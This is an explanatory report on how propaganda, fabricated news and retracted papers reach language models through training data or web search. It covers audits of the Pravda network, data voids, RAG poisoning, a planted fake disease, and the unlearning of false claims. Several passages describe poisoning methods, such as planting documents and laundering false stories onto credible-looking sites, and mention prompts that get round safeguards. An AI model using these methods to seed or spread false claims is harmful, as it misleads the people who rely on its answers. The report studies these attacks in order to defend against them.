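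Learning to weigh sources could still reduce the number of false stories a model accepts, much as a list of unreliable sites can, even if the model continues to accept fabrications in reputable outlets. A model might also learn that a newspaper is less reliable on some subjects than others, but Ashkinaze and colleagues note that no large dataset rates sources by subject.

If a model judges reliability by agreement with the rest of the corpus, a launderer could also make a site look reliable by filling it mostly with copied, accurate news. The news that DC Weekly copied could have made its fabrications, such as the Cartier story, more credible to such a model. Sites that repeat one another's false stories could gain credibility in a similar way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories might mislead models because they seem to support one another.

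## When a chatbot repeats a false story, did it come from training or from search?

When a chatbot repeats the Port Ellery story, the user sees much the same sentence whether it came from training or from search, but the remedy is different. If the story came from search, the company that runs the chatbot can block the page the same day. If it came from training, the company can train the model further, but in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments this sometimes corrected a model's direct answers without correcting the decisions it based on them. The alternative is to remove the story from the training data and wait for the next model.

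*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian-language web text by topic before training. They did this because Russian law suppresses dissent on some subjects, so most Russian pages about those subjects give the state's view. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had tried this.

Blocking pages is faster but may not remove the claim from a chatbot's answers. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a small test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Pages from a list of 191 suspect websites turned up in the searches behind 30 of 34 answers. When the testers excluded those sites, the pages turned up for only one answer. The answers still agreed with the false claims about as often (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other), perhaps because other sites carried the same claims.

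Blocking a source is harder still when other websites launder its articles by reposting them. In *Talking points* (2025), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT had cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT. Blocking RT's own domain would not have excluded the repost.

### How to tell the two apart

The simplest test is to switch search off and ask again. If the chatbot still reports the cracks, it didn't get them from a page it just fetched. That doesn't prove it trained on the false story, because a question such as "Why did inspectors close the Port Ellery bridge?" implies that the story is true, and a model may go along with it. A careful tester would also ask about similar events that nobody has reported. If the model affirms those in 4 percent of its answers and the Port Ellery cracks in 30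 percent, training probably accounts for most of the difference.

If a chatbot stops repeating a false story when search is turned off, its false answer depended on a web page it found. Training may still have made the model more likely to accept that page. Search can also correct a false story that a model learned in training, so a low error rate with search on doesn't show that the model never learned the story.

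The date of a false story can rule out training as its source. In July 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced the capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, but according to the Global Disinformation Index, Russia had not captured it. When the organisation asked Mistral Large, a French model, about the capture, one answer was that Russia had taken the village "as of August 2026". Developers need months to train and test a large model, so this claim almost certainly came from search. An old story is harder to trace because it could be both in the training data and still online.

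Citations don't reliably show whether a false story came from training or from search. A cited page shows what the system found, but the answer may not depend on it, and chatbots often cite pages that contradict their own answers. A missing citation doesn't rule out search either. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to work out the sources from the text of the answers.

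Researchers who have a base model can bypass search by prompting the model to complete a planted article, as DFRLab did with Llama 3.1. But few companies release the base models behind their best chatbots.

### A third of answers, or one in twenty?

The dispute over LLM grooming is mostly about the Pravda network, the group of pro-Kremlin sites whose pages DFRLab found in Common Crawl. The network only copies and translates material from Russian state media, officials and influencers. It has about 150 websites and published some 3.6 million articles in 2024.

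Hardly anyone reads the network's articles. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), and its accounts on X averaged 23 followers. The American Sunlight Project, the non-profit that coined the term "LLM grooming", concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI models.

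NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33.6 percent of their answers, debunked them in 48.2 percent and gave no real answer in the rest. In 56 of the 450 answers, they linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

As evidence of intent, NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, the American whom Linvill and Warren connect with DC Weekly. He told a Moscow conference in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that at least one propagandist had the idea. But the French agency Viginum traced the Pravda network to TigerWeb, a company in Crimea, and Dougan's remark is not evidence of what TigerWeb intended or achieved.

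Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported much lower figures. They asked four chatbots 13 questions in Manchester and Bern, with four separate sessions per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) referred to a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

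| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | Published March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 claims, each with an innocent, a leading and a malign wording | 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them taken from NewsGuard |
| Counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that did so | 33.6% | 5% |
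| Answers that linked to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap is probably due to the wording of the questions. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots explained a ban on Donald Trump's social network that never took place. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and requested a yes or no, which makes it much easier for a chatbot to reject the claim. NewsGuard's malign prompts were designed to produce misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around a model's safeguards.

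In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, Maristany de las Casas asked four chatbots neutral, biased and malicious questions about the war in Ukraine. The chatbots cited sources attributed to the Russian state in 11 percent of answers to the neutral questions, 18 percent for the biased ones and 24 percent for the malicious ones.

A larger effect of this kind could produce both headline figures from the same chatbot. Suppose it repeats a false claim in 5 percent of answers to innocent questions, 30 percent of answers to leading ones and 65 percent of answers to malign ones. An audit that uses equal numbers of each type will find a rate of (5 + 30 + 65)/3, or about 33 percent, while one that asks only innocent questions will find 5 percent. The first figure is a better guide to what a determined user can get out of the chatbot, and the second to what an ordinary user will see.

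Whether an answer counts as misinformation also depends on the scoring rule. Under NewsGuard's rule, the answer "Russian media report a ban, but this is unconfirmed" could count, because a caveat doesn't excuse repeating the claim. Alyukov and colleagues would count an answer only if it confirmed the claim.

The Global Disinformation Index's figures show how much such a rule can change the results. Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70 percent of its answers, but presented it as true in only 28 percent of those, or about 20 percent of all its answers. Mistral repeated claims in 71 percent of its answers and presented them as true in 48 percent of those, or about 34 percent of all its answers. Mistral does much worse than Claude only when the count is limited to claims presented as true.

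The choice of chatbots may have contributed, but the size of its effect is unknown. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including all four brands that Alyukov and colleagues tested, but published only combined results. Companies may also have reacted to the publicity between the two tests. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites by May 2025. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI companies a service for catching false claims. Her observation is also mixed evidence, because the chatbots kept repeating the claims and cited other propaganda sites instead.

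The two audits disagree much less about citations. Alyukov and colleagues collected 32 answers to each of their five questions from NewsGuard, and 14 of those 160 answers, or about 9 percent, referred to Pravda, compared with 12 percent in NewsGuard's audit. Asking for a list of sources may have raised their figure, but the figures are close enough to suggest that both teams found the same chatbots citing the same network. The audits differ in what they count as repeating a false claim.

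### What data voids can explain

Alyukov and colleagues argue that Pravda pages surface because nobody else has written about the subject. None of the 96 answers to their three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, referred to Pravda. Their five questions about obscure claims found only in Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, produced 20 references in 160 answers. They reason that if grooming had worked, the references would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

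This is persuasive for search, because a search for an invented detail finds little besides the pages where it was invented. Sadeghi largely agrees. Asked about the massacre in Bucha, which the world's press covered in detail, all the leading chatbots except China's DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. But several repeated a story about a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen who had supposedly died in a Russian strike, because almost nothing else on the web linked that name to an air force. The two sides differ mainly over whether anyone fills such voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt it, because the network copies everything it can find, whether or not other media have covered the subject.

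The argument is weaker as a test of training, because the pattern fits both explanations. False text in a corpus should also have the most effect where there is little true text to dilute it, so a model trained on Pravda's articles would go wrong on the obscure questions first, just as a search engine would.

Pravda pages in search results also don't easily explain Gemini's answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, yet it never referred to a Pravda site. Microsoft's Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 references to Pravda sites and rarely supported the claims. Gemini might have drawn on other websites or its training, or invented its answers. Alyukov and colleagues think pure invention is unlikely, partly because several chatbots supported the same claims. But models trained on much the same web text would also support the same claims. The team used the chatbots'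 ordinary web interfaces and did not compare answers with search on and off, so we can't tell from its data which explanation is right.

NewsGuard's evidence doesn't establish that chatbots learned the false stories in training, either. It switches between discussing "retrieved data" and training data, and it largely credits the network's success to search engine optimisation (designing pages to rank highly in search results). One of its best examples is the claim that fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. A chatbot cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March, so no company would have had time to train a model on that article and release it.

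### The audits of 2026

Later audits are larger, but their rates vary even more, mostly because they ask about different things.

In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe the biggest study of whether chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda, which they published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in December. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10 percent of the answers to questions drawn from propaganda agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, and the rate was lower for questions drawn from ordinary news. When the models did give the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time.

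The two researchers attribute the higher figures in earlier work mainly to its small scale. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), a preprint of the study, adds that earlier teams did not clearly explain how they wrote their questions. The criticism about scale also applies to the low estimates. The 416 answers from Manchester and Bern came from only 13 questions, and repeated answers to the same question tend to be similar, so changing a few questions could have changed the 5 percent figure considerably.

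But a larger sample can't make up for a different choice of topics. The Global Disinformation Index got its 70 percent by asking only about data voids, on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. It wanted to know how models behave when reliable pages are missing, so it didn't measure how often users run into such topics. The 70 percent figure is compatible with Greene and Shapiro's result of less than 10 percent, because a model can fail often on these topics and still rarely fail overall.

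A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, and its replies ranged from finding no evidence of a Russian capture to stating the capture as fact. A single screenshot of a chatbot repeating propaganda, or refusing to, is therefore weak evidence of what it usually does.

The British think tank Demos tested how AI models respond to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda organisation that the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the claims. Another 31 percent used the organisation's narratives without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent rebutted them. Demos warns of "RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) poisoning", a form of news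 laundering in which someone puts false material on credible-looking websites so that chatbots will find it when they search.

NATO's centre on strategic communications examined citations around Latvia's parliamentary election. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Of the Russian-language answers, 34.6 percent cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8 percent of the English ones and 4.0 percent of the Latvian ones. In a comparison with Sweden's election, the figure for Russian-language answers was 20.9 percent.

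These figures measure citations rather than falsehoods. The answers were generally factual, although the assistants rarely told readers that a source belonged to a state. Pravda accounted for only 1 percent of the hostile citations, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. The share did not rise before the election, so the researchers blame the way the assistants choose sources more than any coordinated campaign.

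The Latvian results also complicate the data-void explanation, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. This may be because a subject can be well documented in Latvian and English but have few independent sources in Russian. The audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found little difference between English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, but it didn't test Russian.

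A search system may also cite a state broadcaster because it can't open a newspaper's article. Quality newspapers usually charge readers or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free, according to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Even a legal ban doesn't seem to keep such sources out. The European Union blocked RT and Sputnik in 2022, but The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that most chatbots still gave users access to their content when Reporters Without Borders tested them.

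### What the audits leave open about training

Citation counts measure search, so the Latvian figures aren't evidence about training. FDD counted citations partly because it is hard to establish whether anyone has poisoned a model's training data. The tests on data voids also mostly concern search, at least where the claims are as recent as the one about Volnoye. Greene and Shapiro's rate of agreement could reflect either, since an answer that repeats a Kremlin narrative looks the same whether the model learned the narrative in training or found it through search.

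The only direct evidence on training therefore comes from the completion tests and the experiments with further training. Waight and colleagues showed that scripted Chinese news can change a model's answers, and DFRLab found one RT article that Llama could reproduce. Neither result shows that the Pravda network has changed any commercial chatbot's answers. Maristany de las Casas concludes that outsiders have too little access to data to say whether grooming is happening on a large scale. That seems right for training, but there is plenty of evidence that chatbots use such pages when they search.

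An automated audit like Greene and Shapiro's could help show, with fairly little effort, whether a false story came from training or search. Auditors would ask a model about false claims older than its knowledge cutoff, with search on and off, and include invented claims that have never appeared online as a control. If the model repeated the real propaganda no more often than the invented claims with search off, it would seem unlikely that propagandists had successfully groomed that model through its training data.

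### The disease that nobody had

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by looking at screens, to show her students how text from the web gets into language models. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in 2024 her team uploaded two fake studies of the condition to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. She also mentioned the condition in blogs.

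The papers contained many warnings that they were fake. The researcher who made up the disease told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the lead author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", that the university and its city don't exist, and that the methods section says the whole paper is made up. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

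When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids to chatbots, they first proposed conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen, they suggested bixonimania. Researchers then cited one of the fake papers in a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real.

She had aimed for the training route and chose her sources with Common Crawl in mind. But she says the chatbots picked up the blogs and preprints "immediately", which suggests search, because a page takes months to pass through a crawl, a corpus and a training run. Search also seems more likely because she had only two papers and a few blog posts, while Souly and colleagues needed 250 planted documents to teach a model a trigger phrase. Still, models seem to have learned "vegetative electron microscopy" from a small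 number of papers, so training can't be ruled out for the later answers. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that ChatGPT might still have suggested the disease a year before the hoax made news, and by then newer models could have been trained on the papers.

Testing with search turned off would have shown whether the story came from training or from search, because if a model still produced "bixonimania", the word must have been in its training data. The test no longer works for future models, which can learn the word from press coverage of the hoax. It would still work on a model whose training data ends after the papers appeared but before the coverage began.

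## Do corrections and retractions reach models?

When the regional newspaper withdraws its story about the Port Ellery bridge, the retraction has to get through the same crawling, filtering and deduplication as the story. The model then has to connect the retraction with the original claim. Nobody seems to have traced a set of news corrections into a finished corpus, so most of the evidence comes from Wikipedia, EU law and especially science.

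### Copies that nobody amends

A newspaper can change only its own page. Each of the forty websites that published the agency's summary has to make the change separately, and news sites often fail to follow up on stories they copied.

When the EU finds a mistake in a published act, it issues a corrigendum, a separate notice that gives the correct wording. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched FineWeb-2, a large multilingual web corpus, for the uncorrected wording of 1,764 passages in French and Italian. At least 124 of the errors were still in the corpus, 113 of them on pages outside the EU's own websites. The true number could be higher, because the search covered at most five candidate pages per error.

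Gracia got a similar but less certain result for Internet standards. For 60 of 2,321 verified errors, the faulty passage appeared on pages that a crawler saved more than a month after somebody reported the mistake. The corrected text appeared on later pages for only two of those 60. But when he counted from the last update to each correction instead of from the report, only two of the 60 cases remained.

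His figures generally warrant some caution. An AI model, Claude, did nearly all the reading and classification, and six of the study's quality checks failed. He also co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool. He reports the failed checks and replaced or abandoned several measurements because of them.

### Old versions in new corpora

If the newspaper deletes its page, a crawler that visited earlier still has a copy. Common Crawl's executive director explains in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that the organisation can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks it to remove pages, Common Crawl leaves them out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools.

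Skrenta was responding to an investigation in The Atlantic, which he calls false and misleading. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the magazine's reporter found articles in the archive that publishers had asked to have removed, and no sign that anyone had modified a content file since 2016. The two sides disagree about whether Common Crawl misled publishers, but on either account, a story saved before its retraction stays in the old files, and a developer who downloads those files will get the story.

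Using only recent crawls doesn't fully solve this. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well several open models predicted each version, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Models usually have lower perplexity on text they trained on, so the month with the lowest perplexity suggests which version the model learned best.

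The training data of one open model, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from around the middle of 2019. Researchers searched the data and found that more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most had come in through Common Crawl, whose newer crawls contain a good deal of old text. Another corpus, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still included copies from other websites.

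This is good evidence that a new version of a page doesn't replace the old ones in a corpus. It is less clear how far this applies to news, since few news articles change as often as a popular Wikipedia page. Cheng and colleagues also measured which wording a model predicted best, not which facts would appear in its answers.

Deduplication could remove either the uncorrected copies of an article or the corrected one. Suppose the newspaper adds a 40-word correction to a 600-word article. The original has 598 three-word sequences and the corrected version has 638, including all the original ones if the note comes at the end. Their similarity is 598/638, or 0.94, so the software will probably treat them as the same document. Keeping the most recently crawled near-copy, as the Olmo 3 team did, preserves the correction if the crawler visited the corrected page last. If it last visited one of the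 uncorrected copies, the software would delete the correction and keep the error. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

In one case, deduplication made a model's knowledge older. The Pile corpus's creators deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. Pythia models trained on the full corpus matched that date closely. A version trained on the deduplicated corpus matched an earlier date, because deduplication removed the extra recent copies and left older copies from the web with more influence.

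### Notices and the claims they withdraw

A retraction notice often has its own page and may give little detail. A reader who remembers the Port Ellery article will understand a notice that says "We have withdrawn an article about the harbour published on 3 May." But nothing in that sentence makes a model less likely to predict "cracked" after "the new bridge at Port Ellery is". A correction could plausibly fail to affect a model this way, though there are no measurements of this for news.

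Repeating a false claim in order to deny it may also lead models trained on the denial to believe the claim. For *Negation Neglect*, researchers fine-tuned a large open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on documents about invented events, such as Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The documents repeatedly warned that the story was false, but the model's average rate of belief in such claims still rose from 2.5 to 88.6 percent. When the same documents were in the prompt, models recognised the claims as false, so they could understand the warnings but did not learn them along with the story.

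In pretraining, a denial is mixed with much other text about the same people and events, so ordinary corrections may do less harm than denials did in this narrow fine-tuning. Still, the result suggests the wording of a correction matters. In the bushfire experiment, training on posts that gave the accurate account led to few false answers. Writing in a notice that the Port Ellery bridge is sound may therefore teach a model more than writing that reports of cracks were wrong.

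Even a well-written notice adds only one document to the training data. With forty false articles and ten true ones, the simple frequency calculation gave "cracked" a probability of 80 percent. Adding one notice that says the bridge is sound lowers it to 40/51, or 78 percent. If deduplication had left three false versions and the notice were the only accurate document, 75 percent of the documents would be false.

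### Corrections that come too late

A correction issued after a model's knowledge cutoff can't be in its training data. Science took three months to discover its impostor, and Der Spiegel had published Claas Relotius for seven years before he was exposed. A model trained in the meantime could have learned from the articles with no sign that anything was wrong.

Scientific retractions can take years. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined retracted papers that English Wikipedia cites. Among the citations analysed, the median time from a paper's publication to its retraction was about 1,930 days, or more than five years. AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

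Retrieval can supply a correction that was published too late for training. But the search has to find the correction notice, and an uncorrected copy on another site may match the user's question better.

### Why science is easier to measure than news

Most modern scientific papers have a DOI, an identifier that stays the same if the paper moves to another website. Journals usually publish a notice when they retract a paper. The Retraction Watch database collects these notices and the reasons for them, and Crossref, which registers DOIs, distributes the database. A researcher can therefore search a corpus for papers known to be retracted.

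News has no widely used equivalent. Articles' headlines and web addresses change, and syndicated copies get new ones. Several outlets removed Victoria Goldiee's articles, and some newspapers quietly changed their obituaries of Maurice Jarre.

Corrections therefore probably reach models less often in news than in science. Famous cases may be an exception. The Relotius scandal produced many articles about his fabrications, and a corpus would probably contain many of them, while most retracted papers get no such attention.

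### Retracted papers in a corpus and on Wikipedia

Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of academic papers that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2023 as part of the Dolma corpus. He found about 12,200 of them, roughly a third. For 115 of the 145 he checked in detail (79 percent), nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. Journals had retracted all these papers before December 2022, so the information needed to remove or label them existed before the collection was released.

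These 12,200 papers should not all be counted as false. Among the papers his search matched, the database listed fabricated or falsified data as a reason for 7 percent and errors or unreliable results for 27 percent. It listed plagiarism for 11 percent, and a plagiarised finding can be correct.

Retracted papers also reach training data through Wikipedia. Shi and colleagues found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on 900 pages. Editors had added 51.5 percent of them before the retraction and another 20.1 percent afterwards without a warning in the text. Citations in these two groups lasted a median of 3.68 years before somebody removed them or added a warning.

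The researchers didn't count warnings that appeared only in the reference list, where a program called RetractionBot usually puts them. Although a careful human reader could find warnings there, excluding them may be about right for a training corpus, because software that extracts text can discard reference lists. In peS2o, Gracia found a references section in only 3 of the 3,001 papers he checked.

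Citations that the bot had flagged tended to get corrected sooner, which suggests that automatic alerts help. Citations of papers that were widely cited in academic work tended to go uncorrected for longer, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a well-known source. These are associations, and the study counted citations rather than false statements. A sentence that cites a retracted paper may still be true. If it is false, training on Wikipedia several times, as the makers of the Pile did, can make the problem worse.

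### Asking ChatGPT about retracted papers

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested whether retractions affect a model's answers. They chose 217 articles that had attracted a lot of attention online, all of which journals had retracted or corrected or other researchers had questioned. They gave ChatGPT 4o-mini each article's title and abstract and asked it to rate the article's quality 30 times.

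None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Seventy-three percent of the articles averaged at least three stars, on a scale where three means "internationally excellent" and four means "world leading". The knowledge cutoff explains very little of this, because only eight of the articles first drew serious criticism after it.

The prompt didn't ask about retractions, so the model might have had information about some of them and left it out. The team therefore took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the replies were at least partly positive, and the model called a claim false in only 1.1 percent of them. One claim it accepted was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of this species is a forgery, and the journal retracted the article in 2012.

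Many of the other claims are hard to judge, because a retraction removes the support for a claim without proving it false. The model was also more careful about some medical subjects, and it never gave a positive reply to five claims, three of them about COVID-19. This may be because so much text debunks such claims, or because OpenAI did extra safety training.

### Asking models directly about retractions

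In a follow-up study, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) directly asked three open-weight models without web access whether 161 of the same articles had been retracted. Journals had retracted all 161 before October 2023.

GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18 percent), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16 percent) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12 percent). All three recognised the same 14 retractions and missed the same 125. By chance, all three would have recognised about one retraction in common at most. The overlap suggests that the models had learned about certain retractions from similar training text and were not just guessing.

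The test favoured the models in several ways. The articles were unusually prominent, so news sites and social media had probably mentioned many of the retractions. The models' training data ended at least nine months after the last retraction. The question also mentioned the possibility of a retraction, which a user asking about a scientific finding would rarely do.

But the prompt may have kept the models from using some of what they had learned. The instruction was to answer about each article "from its title and abstract", and the answer was often that the text gave no sign of a retraction. The models may have checked the abstract for a notice instead of trying to recall one. Asking what happened to the paper after publication might have produced more correct answers.

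Even when models correctly reported a retraction, the detailed explanations they gave were usually wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to data fabrication and reproducibility problems. According to the journal's notice, the paper misreported where the materials came from, what measurements were made and how the data were processed. A model may learn from discussions of a paper that it is discredited without learning the reasons given in the notice.

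False alarms were rare. Thelwall also tested 34,070 articles from eight journals, nearly all of them not retracted. Given only titles and abstracts, the models wrongly reported a retraction in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers, or 0.06 percent. However, retractions are also rare, so even at this rate most of a model's warnings could be wrong. If journals had retracted 200 of 100,000 articles, a model that recognised 15 percent of the retracted ones would correctly flag 30 and wrongly flag about 60 others.

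Models do much better when their input includes the notice. Three articles in the second set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models detected this in eight of nine tests with the full text. In the ChatGPT study, two retraction notices had accidentally replaced abstracts, and their average scores were only 1.01 and 1.13 stars. So the difficulty is in learning the link between a paper and its retraction during training, or in recalling it later.

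### Unlearning a claim

A developer whose model has learned a false claim can try to remove it without training a new model. Unlearning changes the weights so that the model no longer produces certain information, ideally without affecting anything else. A simple method, gradient difference, updates the weights θ as follows:

θ_new = θ − η·w_r·∇L_retain + η·w_f·∇L_forget

L_retain is the model's loss on text it should retain, and L_forget is its loss on text it should forget. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The update lowers L_retain and raises L_forget. η sets the size of each step, and w_r and w_f set the weight of each goal. A related method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), also makes unwanted answers less likely, but its updates shrink once those answers are much less likely than they were in the original model.

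*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, August 2026) tested whether such methods remove a claim or only the answers to certain questions about it, using two small open models, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3 8B. One of its three test sets contained 141 claims from 91 papers that journals later retracted.

For each claim, the researchers wrote questions in several formats, such as multiple choice and true or false, and divided them into two groups. They trained the model to forget the answers in one group and tested it on both. If the model had forgotten the claim itself, it should have failed on both groups. They also tested the model on claims it was supposed to keep, which came from papers that the retracted ones cited, and on general knowledge, using a standard test called MMLU.

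The table shows the percentage of correct answers after unlearning with the first group of questions. The NPO version includes a term for text the model should keep.

| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Claims from cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
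| OLMo, NPO | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama, before | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama, NPO | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |

Gradient difference did little damage here, but it mostly changed answers to the questions used for unlearning. OLMo's score on those questions fell by almost half, while its score on other questions about the same claims fell by only six points. A user who phrased a question differently would probably still get the retracted claim.

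The exception is Llama with NPO, which failed on both groups. It also lost almost 14 points on MMLU and about 17 on the claims from cited papers, so NPO had removed much more knowledge than intended.

Even this may not be real forgetting. When Paul and colleagues used the second group of questions for unlearning instead, Llama's score on that group fell to 1.8 percent. A model that knew nothing about the claims would score much higher by guessing, since it would get about half the true-or-false questions right. Llama seems to have learned to avoid the right answers, or to give answers in a form that didn't count.

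Transfer between the two groups was less consistent than the researchers' summary of "minimal transfer" suggests. When they used the second group, gradient difference also lowered OLMo's score on the first group, from 87.9 to 54.9 percent. But OLMo's score on the claims from cited papers also fell, by 19 points, so some of the drop probably came from general damage to the model. The team tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

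### Editing a claim

For news, removing a false story from a model would often not be enough. A user who asks about the Port Ellery bridge needs to hear that the newspaper withdrew its story. A model without any record of the story could still present it as true if a search returned an uncorrected copy.

Knowledge editing is meant to replace a fact instead of deleting it. Some methods involve finding the weights that connect a subject with an attribute, such as the Port Ellery bridge with "cracked", and changing them so that the model produces "sound". Such an edit may change the direct answer but not related ones, so the model might still advise lorry drivers to avoid the bridge. Tian and Rizoiu's attempt to correct false claims about capital cities left a similar gap. Paul and colleagues did not test editing, and no published study seems to have tested it on news stories that outlets later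 withdrew.

### Checking the corpus before training

The alternative is to remove the text and train again. Only this ensures that a document had no influence on the model, provided the developer finds every copy. Retraining a large model because of one news story would be far too expensive, but developers regularly train new models anyway, and checking the corpus before the next run would cost very little by comparison.

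Developers can check scientific papers for retractions fairly easily by looking up each DOI in a retraction database or, if the corpus doesn't keep DOIs, by comparing titles and years. Gracia compared titles and years and got 12,651 matches in peS2o. In a sample of 150 matches, 145 were correct, and the errors were typically other publications of the same work. Deleting every match would therefore remove about 400 documents that nobody had retracted.

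The database that records retractions also has to be accurate. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) examined 47,720 records that OpenAlex, a free index of research, had marked as retracted, and found that some of the papers had not been retracted. Gracia looked for the opposite error in October 2026 and found that OpenAlex had missed only 5 of 397 retracted papers. A developer could catch some of these errors by combining two databases.

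Removing the papers wouldn't remove everything based on them. In Gracia's sample, other publications cited 53 percent of the retracted papers at least a year after the retraction. Press releases and news reports about the original findings would also stay in the corpus.

### Labelling instead of deleting

If a developer deletes a retracted paper from the training data, the model can't learn from it that the paper was withdrawn. The developer could instead keep the paper and add a label. Gracia tested how models respond to labels in a prompt, using 59 EU corrections. He first asked five models questions whose answers depended on the correction, without giving them any documents. The models gave one definite version in 127 of 295 answers, and 45 percent of those were wrong. He then showed them both versions side by side, and they picked the corrected one in 53 percent of cases, little better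 than chance.

When he added the dates and marked one version as a corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time. This is unsurprising because the label largely reveals the answer, but it does show that the models had lacked the information and could use it once they had it.

A label in the training data might not work as well. In *Negation Neglect*, the model learned false claims even from documents full of warnings. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned to discount text with a tag that marked it as unreliable. A label might work if the developer used the same one on many retracted documents and the rest of the corpus contradicted those documents. Nobody seems to have tried this with real retractions.

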